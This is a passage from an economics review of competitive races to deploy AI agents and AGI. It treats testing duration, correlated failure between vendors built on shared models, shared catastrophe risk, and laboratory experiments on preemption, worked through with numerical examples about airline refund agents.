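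Shahanaghi also finds that outlets facing a preemption threat become more credible over time, so a later report attracts a larger audience if nobody else has published first. This partly offsets the pressure to hurry, and competition is most harmful early in the race. The outlets least able to confirm a story are the most careless, because they are the most likely to be beaten to publication if they wait.

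Competition can even make firms more careful. *The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) models two news outlets whose readers see which one published first but not how much research either did. An outlet that publishes second and gets the story right stands out as one that checked. If a scoop is worth little, the chance to stand out matters more than the risk of losing the scoop, and two outlets do more research than one. If a scoop is worth a lot, they do less. But if readers know nothing about timing, or know exactly how long each outlet took, competition only reduces research.

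Like the readers in Pant and Trombetta's model, buyers of AI agents can see who launched first but seldom how much each vendor tested. Both models assume that errors eventually come to light, as false news stories often do, but a refund agent's mistakes can go unnoticed among thousands of correct payments. Reputation will restrain vendors most where customers notice errors and can trace them to a particular agent.

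### How well the testing race fits AI agents

The zero-profit result depends on the loser earning nothing, which is unusual. An airline that deploys an agent second still cuts its costs. Even in science, where researchers compete hard for priority, second place is worth something. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that structural biology teams beaten to a discovery received 21% fewer citations.

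Bobtcheff and colleagues extend their model to a follower that earns something when the project is good. If the second airline made $1 million, half of what the first gains, two airlines that saw each other's failures would test for 2.1 months instead of 1.4 and launch at 89% confidence. The share of bad agents that get launched would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Without discounting, each airline would expect to earn $500,000, because it could get that much by letting the other go first. Both airlines test longer as the follower's profit gets closer to the leader's.

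AI developers may face more pressure to release first than airlines do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) argues that an AI model with many users attracts more of them, so the first release has a large advantage and competition keeps developers' testing time short. An airline has no obvious advantage of this sort from releasing a refund agent first, since passengers do not choose an airline based on how many others use its agent.

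The model also assumes that a single failure proves an agent is bad. Agents built on language models can succeed and then fail at the same task under identical conditions, which is why Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as a separate part of reliability. Suppose a good agent fails at a rate of 0.1 a month and a bad one at 0.5. One failure would then cut an airline's confidence that the agent is good from 80% to 44%, and the airline would need four more months of its own tests without a failure to get back to 80%. An airline in a hurry might be tempted to dismiss the failure as bad luck. The winner's curse would be weaker, because a rival that had seen one failure might still be testing.

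Most firms would repair an agent that failed a test. Testing then improves the product as well as measuring it, and a firm's choice is closer to that of a scientist deciding how long to develop an idea before publishing. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) analyzes races in which researchers make breakthroughs privately and let them mature at the risk of losing priority.

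In a simplified example, an agent is worth 10(1 − e^(−0.2*m*)) million dollars after *m* months of repairs, and the airline again discounts at 5% a month. With no rival, the airline should launch after 8.0 months, when the agent has reached 80% of its potential value. Now suppose a rival may launch at any moment, at a rate of 0.15 a month, and would leave the airline with nothing. This threat has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5% to 20%, so the airline should launch after 3.5 months, at 50% of potential value. If repairs worked twice as fast and the threat stayed the same, it should launch after 2.7 months, at 67% of potential value.

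*Researcher's Dilemma* finds that more efficient researchers always let their ideas mature longer than less efficient opponents do. Together with Shahanaghi's result on ability, this suggests that the least tested agents will tend to come from the firms worst at testing and repairing them.

Firms can also launch in stages. In the model of robotics and similar markets in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), firms deploy a little at first, partly to learn from use, and expand once their machines are more productive. An airline that lets its AI agent handle 1% of refunds, with staff checking the results, may be testing the agent under real conditions rather than rushing.

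Being able to withdraw an agent can nevertheless lead competing firms to test less and release more bad agents. If an airline in the original example could withdraw a bad agent early and lose $4 million instead of $8 million, it would break even at 67% confidence. Two rivals that saw each other's failures would then launch after three weeks instead of six, and half of all bad agents would reach passengers instead of a quarter. The airlines' expected profit would still be zero, because losses from the extra bad launches would cancel out the savings on each one.

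## Races between firms whose AI may fail in the same way

In the testing race, both airlines were testing the same agent, which was either good for both or bad for both. Vendors usually sell different agents but build many of them on the same few AI models. A flaw in one agent therefore makes a flaw in another built on the same model more likely, though not certain. Correlated failure is the tendency of agents built on similar models to be unsafe or unreliable together.

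Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, examine how correlated failure changes two competing firms' launch dates. In their model, the second firm to launch keeps part of the market and can learn from the first firm's mistakes.

### Two vendors and two periods

Suppose two vendors each have a refund agent. Each can launch now, or test the agent for one period and then decide. The outcome depends on six quantities:

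- *λ* is the chance that a vendor's agent is unsafe.
- *L* is the vendor's loss from launching an unsafe agent, as a multiple of what a safe one would earn in one period without competition.
- *β* is the chance that testing exposes an unsafe agent. Tests never fail a safe one.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the two agents' safety. At 0 their risks are independent, and at 1 both agents are safe or both are unsafe.
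- *k* is the share of the market that a vendor keeps in the second period if it launched a safe agent alone in the first. It lies between one-half and one.
- *δ* is the weight the vendors give to second-period profits.

An unsafe agent always causes harm in the period it launches. Everyone sees the harm, and the vendor withdraws the agent without further loss. Test results stay private. Vendors that launch together split the market, profits, and losses equally.

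Suppose a lone vendor earns $10 million a period from a safe agent and loses $50 million from an unsafe one, so *L* is 5. Suppose also that *λ* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.5 and *δ* is 1. The chance that both agents are safe is then (1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*), or 72%, and the chance that both are unsafe is 12%.

### Perfect tests and a rush to launch

If tests catch every unsafe agent, an early launch teaches a vendor nothing that it could not learn by waiting. Its expected first-period result, as a multiple of the $10 million, is

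*E*ₛ = (1 − *λ*) − *λL* = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

A vendor launching alone would therefore lose $2 million on average in the first period, and the two vendors' combined earnings would be highest if both waited.

An early launch can still pay because it wins a larger share of the market later. That share matters only if both agents are safe, since a vendor whose rival has failed gets the whole market anyway. The gain from moving first is therefore the extra share multiplied by the chance that both are safe:

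*E*ₚ = *δ*(1 − *λ*)(1 − *λ* + *ρλ*)(*k* − ½) = 0.72(*k* − ½)

This comes to 0.216 if the early vendor keeps 80% of the market, 0.144 if it keeps 70%, and 0.072 if it keeps 60%. The table shows each vendor's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| | Early vendor keeps 80% | Keeps 70% | Keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both launch early | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Both wait | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
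| Launch early while the rival waits | 4.56 | 3.84 | 3.12 |
| Wait while the rival launches early | 2.24 | 2.96 | 3.68 |
| Equilibrium | Both launch early | Both launch early, or both wait | Both wait |

At 80%, each vendor does better by launching early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch early, and each earns $1 million less than if both had waited. At 70%, a vendor does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait, but earns $0.44 million more by launching early if it expects its rival to do so. Both launching early is then a fear-of-missing-out equilibrium. At 60%, each vendor does better by waiting, whatever its rival does.

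In general, a rush is certain if *E*ₚ is larger than the expected first-period loss, and possible if *E*ₚ is between half that loss and the whole of it. The threshold for joining a rush is half as high because vendors that launch together also split the loss. Splitting the loss is a reasonable assumption for refund errors, which grow with the number of refunds an agent handles. It is less reasonable for a fine or a ruined reputation, which may cost a vendor just as much when it has half the customers. If each unsafe agent cost its vendor the full $50 million, each vendor would lose $6 million in the first period by launching together, instead of $1 million, and they would not both launch early even at 80%. Even if losses are split, the rush ends once an unsafe agent would cost a lone vendor more than about $62 million (an *L* of about 6.2).

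### Why similar agents make a rush more likely

Choi and colleagues find that, with perfect tests, vendors are less cautious when their agents are similar. Suppose the early vendor keeps 77% of the market. If the agents' risks are independent, *E*ₚ is 0.173, and both rushing and waiting are equilibria. If the risks are perfectly correlated, *E*ₚ is 0.216 and a rush is certain. A rush becomes certain at a correlation of about 0.63.

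With independent risks, a vendor that waits has a 16% chance of finding that its own agent is safe and its rival's is not, which would leave it alone in the market. With perfectly correlated risks this cannot happen, because if its agent is safe, so is its rival's, and the two will have to compete.

Whether firms rush depends less on correlation here than on the early vendor's share. A rush is certain above a share of 81% if the risks are independent and above 75% if they are perfectly correlated, so correlation affects whether a rush is certain only when the share is between 75% and 81%. Correlation matters more when the risk is higher. If each agent had a 50% chance of being unsafe, perfect correlation would raise the chance that both are safe from 25% to 50%.

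Correlation also affects customers after a rush. In the example, moving from independent to perfectly correlated risks cuts the chance that at least one agent is unsafe from 36% to 20%, but raises the chance that both are unsafe from 4% to 20%. With perfect correlation, failures are rarer, but each one leaves customers with no working agent to switch to.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

Real tests miss some faults, and an early launch can reveal them. A vendor with no rival would gain $8 million in expected first-period profit by launching now. If its tests catch a share *β* of unsafe agents, testing first would avoid that share of the $10 million it expects to lose from an unsafe agent. It should therefore wait only if *β* is above 80%.

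A vendor with a rival can also wait to see how the rival's agent performs. At a correlation of 0.5, a failure by the rival's agent raises the chance that the vendor's own agent is unsafe from 20% to 60%, while a success lowers it to 10%. After a rival's failure, a vendor whose own tests found no problems should launch only if those tests catch more than about 87% of unsafe agents.

If each vendor waits for the other to go first, both may launch too late. Suppose the agents' risks are perfectly correlated, tests catch 85% of unsafe agents, and an early vendor keeps only 55% of the market. If one vendor launches early, it earns $2.4 million, and the other, which learns from that launch whether its own agent is safe, earns $3.6 million. If both wait, each earns $2.6 million, so neither will go first. Yet together they would earn $6 million if one or both launched early, and only $5.2 million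 if both wait. They earn so little when both wait partly because they keep their test results private, so an unsafe agent stays off the market only if both vendors' tests catch it, which happens 72% of the time.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry. Competition can cause either this or a race to the bottom, depending on the risk, the quality of the tests and the early vendor's share. The table applies their thresholds to perfectly correlated agents when the early vendor keeps 80% of the market.

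| Tests catch | Chance that the agents are unsafe | What the vendors do | What maximizes their joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 19.8% | Both launch early | Launching early |
| 90% | 19.8% to 22.3% | Both launch early | Waiting |
| 90% | 22.3% to 24.2% | Both launch early, or both wait | Waiting |
| 90% | Above 24.2% | Both wait | Waiting |
| 75% | Below 24.2% | Both launch early | Launching early |
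| 75% | 24.2% to 25.0% | One launches early | Launching early |
| 75% | 25.0% to 26.2% | Both wait | Launching early |
| 75% | Above 26.2% | Both wait | Waiting |

Competition can make the vendors launch too soon when the tests are good and wait too long when they are poor. If the two periods count equally, the threshold between good and poor tests is *β* = √(1/(2*k*)), which is 79% when the early vendor keeps 80% of the market and 95% when it keeps 55%.

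Better tests do not necessarily delay a launch. If the risk is 20% and the early vendor keeps 80% of the market, both vendors launch early even when their tests are perfect. Launching early is their best joint choice while tests catch fewer than 89% of unsafe agents. Once tests catch more, launching early is premature, because the vendors could have found the faults more cheaply by testing.

Correlation between the agents' risks is less decisive when tests are imperfect. Vendors can rush to launch for fear of missing out even if those risks are independent. High correlation can strengthen either the pressure to launch or the temptation to wait and watch a rival, and it strengthens the latter when the rival's experience is more informative than a vendor's own tests.

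Insufficient entry hurts the vendors but may not hurt the public. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe agent would do enough social damage, and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when neither vendor launches early. In that case, the vendors' reluctance to go first may protect customers from a launch that would have been profitable for the industry.

### Races in which everyone bears the disaster

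In several recent models, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. A disaster in these models hurts every competitor, including those that held back.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of such a disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the cost of a disaster to each developer, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The developers' expected payoffs are:

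- first to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a developer goes first or second, so it does not affect which is better. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each developer $200 billion, and the loser gets nothing. Each developer prefers going first if the prize exceeds $11.1 billion, but deployment is profitable only above $33.3 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region, where developers race although they expect to lose money. If a disaster cost twice as much, the region would grow, because its lower limit would stay the same while its upper limit rose to $55.6 billion.

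The argument depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. With a prize of $20 billion, a developer expects to lose $12 billion if it deploys first, $20 billion if its rival does, and nothing if neither deploys. Waiting is therefore also stable if each developer trusts the other to wait, and the race has the structure of a fear-of-missing-out equilibrium. Tan sets aside the possibility that both wait by studying a race already under way, in which each side treats the other's acceleration as given.

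In this model, the race gets worse when a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it believes that its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance, going first appears to save it $10 billion in expected disaster costs. That saving cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy for a prize of any size. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. Guaranteeing the loser 40% would raise the prize needed for a developer to deploy from $11.1 billion to $55.6 billion, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two developers together.

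In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a high enough risk of disaster deters firms from racing. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI and can pause or resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, with the leader eventually pausing to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

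Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year when they race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as their technology. If both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow by only 2% a year, but they are still better off if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 2%. In Tan's model, a developer chooses whether to go first or second in a race that one developer will finish, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, it can stop and keep earning while it watches whether its rival stops too.

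Openness about progress is also more likely to help when firms can still match a rival's move. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that visible progress makes firms launch sooner, but in their race the first launch ends the contest, so the other firm cannot respond.

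The models differ on whether more competitors make disaster more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that becomes disastrous beyond an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The number of competitors is therefore a poor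 guide to danger, as it was to launch dates in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources for safety as well as speed, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. The school adds that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to go slower itself.

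In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) doubts that one firm's restraint achieves much, because rivals would only partly match it. Gan models three AI companies during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. In the model, a shared limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

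The model separates two reasons for racing: each company wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Removing it second closes a smaller share. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% with the 25% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, companies also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their discoveries at once, because none can then get ahead.

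### Firms that buy the same agent

Two airlines that buy the same refund agent resemble Gan's companies with shared discoveries, because neither can keep a technical lead. According to Choi and colleagues, the first company to launch keeps a larger share of the market because its users supply data that improve the product, its own AI helps it build the next version, and customers find it costly to switch. These advantages go mainly to the agent's developer or vendor. An airline that deploys first may be ahead only for the months until its competitor signs the same contract.

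The airlines' failures, on the other hand, will be closely correlated, though not perfectly, because each airline connects the agent to its own booking system and fare rules. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms hold back to learn from each other when correlation is high and the first-mover advantage is small. Vendors may therefore rush to sell an agent that airlines hesitate to use.

That prediction assumes that an airline without an agent loses little while it watches. If passengers switch quickly to a competitor with faster refunds, as in the earlier example of adoption on a known schedule, the airlines could still race to deploy agents.

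Tan's cancellation result mostly does not apply to airlines. When airline A's agent sends out wrong refunds, A and its passengers bear the cost, and airline B may even gain customers. Tan makes the same point with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not attack avoids disaster. In the numerical example, if waiting protected a developer, that developer would not race to deploy for a prize below $33.3 billion, and a costlier disaster would raise that figure. An airline that risks a large loss of its own therefore has a reason to keep testing. The exception is a failure that turns passengers or regulators against every airline's agents, including those of airlines that waited.

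### Agents that firms can withdraw or restrict

In Choi and colleagues' model, the rush to launch depends on vendors being able to withdraw an unsafe agent after one period. A vendor with no rival, whose tests catch 70% of unsafe agents, expects to earn $6 million by launching early and $5 million by testing first. If it could not withdraw the agent, an unsafe launch would cost it $50 million in each period. Launching early would then lose $4 million on average, so the vendor would test first.

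Two competing vendors would also stop rushing if they couldn't withdraw their agents. With perfect tests and an early vendor's share of 80%, each earned $3.4 million when both launched early. Without the option to withdraw, each would lose $2 million, so neither would launch early if the other did. As in the testing race, the option to withdraw leads vendors to launch more unsafe agents.

Choi and colleagues summarize two other analyses that bear on this choice. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a risky technology slowly at first and faster later. Joshua Gans found that whether to delay AI until its harms are understood depends on whether those harms are reversible and how people learn about them. People learn nothing about a harm from delay alone if they can discover it only by using the technology.

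Withdrawing an agent does not undo what it has done. An airline can switch off a refund agent in minutes, but it may never recover the money the agent has already paid out. If the airline has dismissed the staff who used to handle refunds, it may also be slow to switch the agent off. For early deployment to be a reversible experiment, an airline has to keep those staff and check the agent's work often enough to catch errors while they are few.

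Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage before anyone notices a fault. Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows how a lack of such limits can lead a firm to use AI less as AI improves. More capable agents do more valuable work, but firms often give them wider access to data and systems, so a security breach does more harm. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, *a*, and how much to spend on security, *s*. With capability *c*, organizational readiness *m* and breach severity *h*, its profit is

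(*c* + *m*)*a* − *a*²/2 − [*a*/(*a* + *s*)]*hac* − *s*

The third term is the expected loss from a breach. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more harmful, while security spending makes it less likely. If *hc* is greater than 1 and the firm chooses its best security spending, the best scope of deployment is *c* + *m* + 1 − 2√(*hc*).

Let *h* and *m* both be 4. At a capability of 1, the firm chooses a scope of 2. At a capability of 4, it cuts the scope to 1, and it doesn't return to 2 until capability reaches 9. If better access controls kept the agent's permissions at their original level, the scope would instead rise from 2 to 5 and then to 10.

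Profit falls only if the firm has to use the more capable agent with its wider access. In the example, profit drops from 2 to 0.5 as capability rises from 1 to 4, so a firm with a choice would keep the older agent or restrict the new one. Sukwoong Choi presents the link between capability and access as a condition that holds in some firms, and cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. The survey shows that excessive access is common, but not that it grows with capability.

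Restrictions can also remove the conflict between the two vendors. Suppose each limits its agent to small refunds, which cuts the profit from a safe agent from $10 million to $7.5 million a period and the loss from an unsafe one from $50 million to $25 million. A lone early launch then earns an average of $1 million in the first period instead of losing $2 million, and launching early maximizes the vendors' joint profit. The vendors would still have to keep the limits in place, which may be difficult if airlines prefer an agent that can approve larger refunds. Each vendor may then be tempted to loosen its limits before the other does, and they would compete over permissions instead of launch dates.

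## Laboratory experiments on preemption

A firm may launch an agent early because it fears a rival, or because it is impatient, overconfident or short of cash. Researchers can rarely tell these motives apart using records of real launches. In a laboratory, they can give the same people the same decision with and without a rival, and pay them based on their performance.

### An investment that only one person can take

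Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, asked 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz to decide when to invest. In each round, the computer gave each student a private cost of between 50 and 80 points. A line on the screen showed the investment's value, which started at 50 and moved by 3% five times a second, slightly more often up than down. A student who pressed the space bar earned the current value minus the cost, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment, leaving anyone still waiting with nothing.

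Each student played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then 10 more alone. In the groups, only the first to invest earned anything, and nobody learned whether a rival had invested until the round ended. The computer formed new groups every round, for a total of 600 three-person markets. The opportunity lasted an average of about 29 seconds for half of the students and about 67 seconds for the other half, who had more to gain from waiting.

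A student playing alone should wait until the value reaches 1.5 times the cost if the opportunity is short-lived, or 1.8 times if it is long-lived. In a group of three, a student who waits for a larger profit is more likely to lose the investment to someone with a lower cost. In equilibrium, a student in the group invests at a value of at most two-thirds of their own cost plus a third of the highest possible cost, and usually close to that limit.

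| Student's cost | Best value alone, short-lived | Best value alone, long-lived | Equilibrium value in a group, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| 60 | 90 | 108 | 67 |
| 70 | 105 | 126 | 73 |

The students invested much sooner when they had rivals. After correcting for rounds that ended before a student had invested, the median value at investment was 66 or 67 in the groups, compared with about 80 for students alone with the short-lived opportunity and 87 for students alone with the long-lived one. These figures come from the 2008 working paper. The journal article, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), reaches the same main conclusions.

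The students' choices were close to equilibrium in the groups, but when alone, most invested well before the value reached the level that would have earned them the most. An early launch therefore does not prove preemption, since people also move too soon without competitors.

Every student played alone first, then in groups, then alone again for the last 10 rounds, which helps to rule out practice as part of the reason for the difference. With the short-lived opportunity, the average value at investment was 81 when students first played alone, 69 in the groups and 80 when they played alone again. This is strong evidence that the rivals caused students to invest earlier. With the long-lived opportunity, the average fell from 96 to 70 in the groups and recovered only to 79. Anderson and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to the experience of competing, because people who always played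 alone in an earlier experiment learned to wait longer.

Students who were alone waited for higher values when the opportunity was long-lived, but its longer life made no significant difference in the groups. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' testing race, more patient rivals likewise launch no later. If the result carries over to AI agents, a firm with no competitor would test for longer when further testing was more beneficial, but firms in a race that only one can win would not.

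The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the rounds in which someone invested, and the student with the highest cost won less than 5%. When the student with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points, a third of the average gap. This suggests that the firm with the most to gain from an agent will usually deploy first. But the computer told each student the exact cost. An airline has to estimate what its agent's errors will cost, and if it underestimates that cost, it will act like a low-cost firm.

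The students' profit margins departed from equilibrium. In equilibrium, a student accepts about one point less profit for every three points of extra cost. Most of the evidence suggests that students instead aimed for roughly the same profit whatever their cost, although the pattern is closer to equilibrium when the analysis gives more weight to the rounds with the most money at stake. In simulations, a student who used the best fixed margin gave up less than one cent a round.

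The margins also shrank with experience. In the rounds where the value rose highest, the fitted trend starts at 7.1 points for the short-lived opportunity and falls by about 0.1 points a round. For the long-lived one, it starts at 7.8 points and falls by about 0.2 a round. The most profitable fixed margin against the other students' choices was 7.5 points.

Losing seems to have caused much of this decline. Students whose rival invested first cut their next margin by about 40% of the profit that had been available when the rival moved. Students who won and then saw that they could have waited longer did not significantly raise their margins. Together, these two reactions explain only about 5% of the variation in how margins changed, so the pattern is only a tendency. Even so, a company that has just lost a race may be the most likely to rush its next launch.

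### Private news and visible moves

The students in that experiment could all see how much the investment was worth, but firms often learn at different times that a technology is ready. Brunnermeier and Morgan tested a game with this feature on 192 students at Berkeley. Six students each held an asset whose price rose by 2% about every half second. At a random moment, the asset's true value stopped rising but its price kept going up. Each student learned this from a private message that arrived after a random delay. The first three to sell received the price at which they sold, and the other three received only the true value.

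A student who has received the message gains by waiting, unless three others sell first. In equilibrium, everyone waits for a fixed time after the message. The wait is shorter if the messages arrive close together, because each student then knows that the others have probably heard too. If students can see each other's sales, the first sale should lead everyone else to sell immediately. The table gives, in periods, the predictions and the results for the last 25 rounds of each session.

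| | Messages within 90 periods, sales hidden | Messages within 50 periods, sales hidden | Messages within 90 periods, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait after the message | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| Actual wait, first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Actual wait, third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 | |
| Predicted gap between sales | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Actual gap, first to second sale | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
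| Actual gap, second to third sale | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Students waited less when the messages came closer together, as predicted, but the difference was smaller than in equilibrium. The waits in the table are too short because they leave out students who were still waiting when the round ended. After correcting for this, the estimated wait with hidden sales is 17 periods when the messages were further apart, compared with a predicted 23, and 11 periods when they were closer together, compared with a predicted 5.

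Vendors that build on the same AI model are like the students who heard at nearly the same time. When a developer releases a better model, every vendor learns of it on the same day and knows that its competitors have too. A vendor that keeps testing therefore has little reason to think its competitors haven't noticed.

Making sales visible changed how the followers behaved but had no significant effect on how long the first seller waited. Once one student had sold, a second usually sold within about two seconds, whether or not the second student's own message had arrived. Vendors may copy each other's launches in the same way, but the students had a stronger reason to follow than most firms do, because only two places were left after the first sale.

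Some students sold before they had received any message. In more than 10% of the rounds with the longer message window, three of the six sold before the true value had stopped rising, which never happens in equilibrium. Early sales became more common the longer the price had been climbing. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that these students were locking in a gain once it reached a level that satisfied them. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a firm lowers its standards over time because its rival has probably made progress. The students in this experiment became hastier over time even though they could not infer anything about their rivals from how much time had passed.

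### Safe or fast development

Neither experiment tested the choice between speed and safety alone. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned one point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned two each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

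After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The participant who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

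The next table shows the expected points, calculated from these rules, for participants who make the same choice in every round. It also shows the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

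At a maximum risk of 10%, two participants who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both avoid it, so choosing Unsafe is not a mistake. At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, both choosing Unsafe is a fear-of-missing-out equilibrium.

Participants could also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes careful play harder to sustain. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, someone facing a rival who always chose Safe could win by half a step by choosing Unsafe just once. This would carry only a 10% chance of a setback and raise the expected payoff from 59 points to 99, so a rival's promise to be careful would give a participant a reason to take that risk.

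Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations), although samples of this size could miss a modest effect. Participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. In the 10% version, which was added later, people chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the three versions ran on different dates and drew different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analyzed participants at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. With controls for nationality and other traits, the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

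The best predictor of a participant's choice was what the rival had just done. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%. This figure comes from an exploratory analysis. When the planned analysis included a separate baseline for each pair, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. To establish that one Unsafe move causes another, an experimenter would have to control the rival's moves, for example by having a computer play them.

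The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the statistical significance of this effect depended on which other variables the analysis included. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again. The rules also gave trailing participants a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so participants who expected to lose could collect the higher pay for Unsafe choices at no risk.

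Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. It also did not test commitments or sanctions. The nearest thing to a sanction was a larger risk of a setback, which resembles a stiffer penalty for a careless winner. Raising that risk from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect. Fernández Domingos and Han propose future experiments on transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

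### From volunteers to firms

The volunteers in the three experiments played for a few dollars and decided alone. At an airline, engineers, lawyers and managers all have a say in when to launch an agent. A cautious legal department could slow the decision, and a sales team with a quarterly target could hurry it. The experiments included nothing comparable to either influence.

The volunteers also repeated the same decision many times within an hour or two. An airline may launch a refund agent only once, so the first rounds of an experiment are probably a better guide to its behavior than the last. In Anderson and colleagues' first competitive rounds, students already settled for far smaller profits than they did when alone. The profits they accepted fell further after repeated defeats, which may matter more for vendors because they release new versions every few months.

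Firms that meet repeatedly can reward a rival's patience or punish its haste. The experiments by Anderson and colleagues and by Brunnermeier and Morgan prevented this by reshuffling the groups after every round. In other laboratory markets, pairs of competitors often try to collude, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that two investors might also do so in their game. Both experiments may therefore overstate how hastily two airlines that have competed on the same routes for decades would act.

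The prizes were also more lopsided than in most markets for AI agents, where the second firm to deploy still earns something. Anderson and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the first mover's share of the reward, which would show how quickly the pressure to move first weakens as the second mover's share grows.

Acting too early in these experiments could hurt only the participants. When a student invested too early, the only loss was profit that a participant might have earned, and when a reckless company in the AI race had a setback, it lost its own points. The results are therefore evidence about whether people act before the stand-alone or joint-profit date, but not about whether they act before the social date. People might be more careful if their haste could cost a stranger money, or less careful if someone else bore the losses.

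## Evidence from races in science, medicines and software

Scientists, software companies and drug developers have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and economists have measured how they trade speed against care.

### Protein structures

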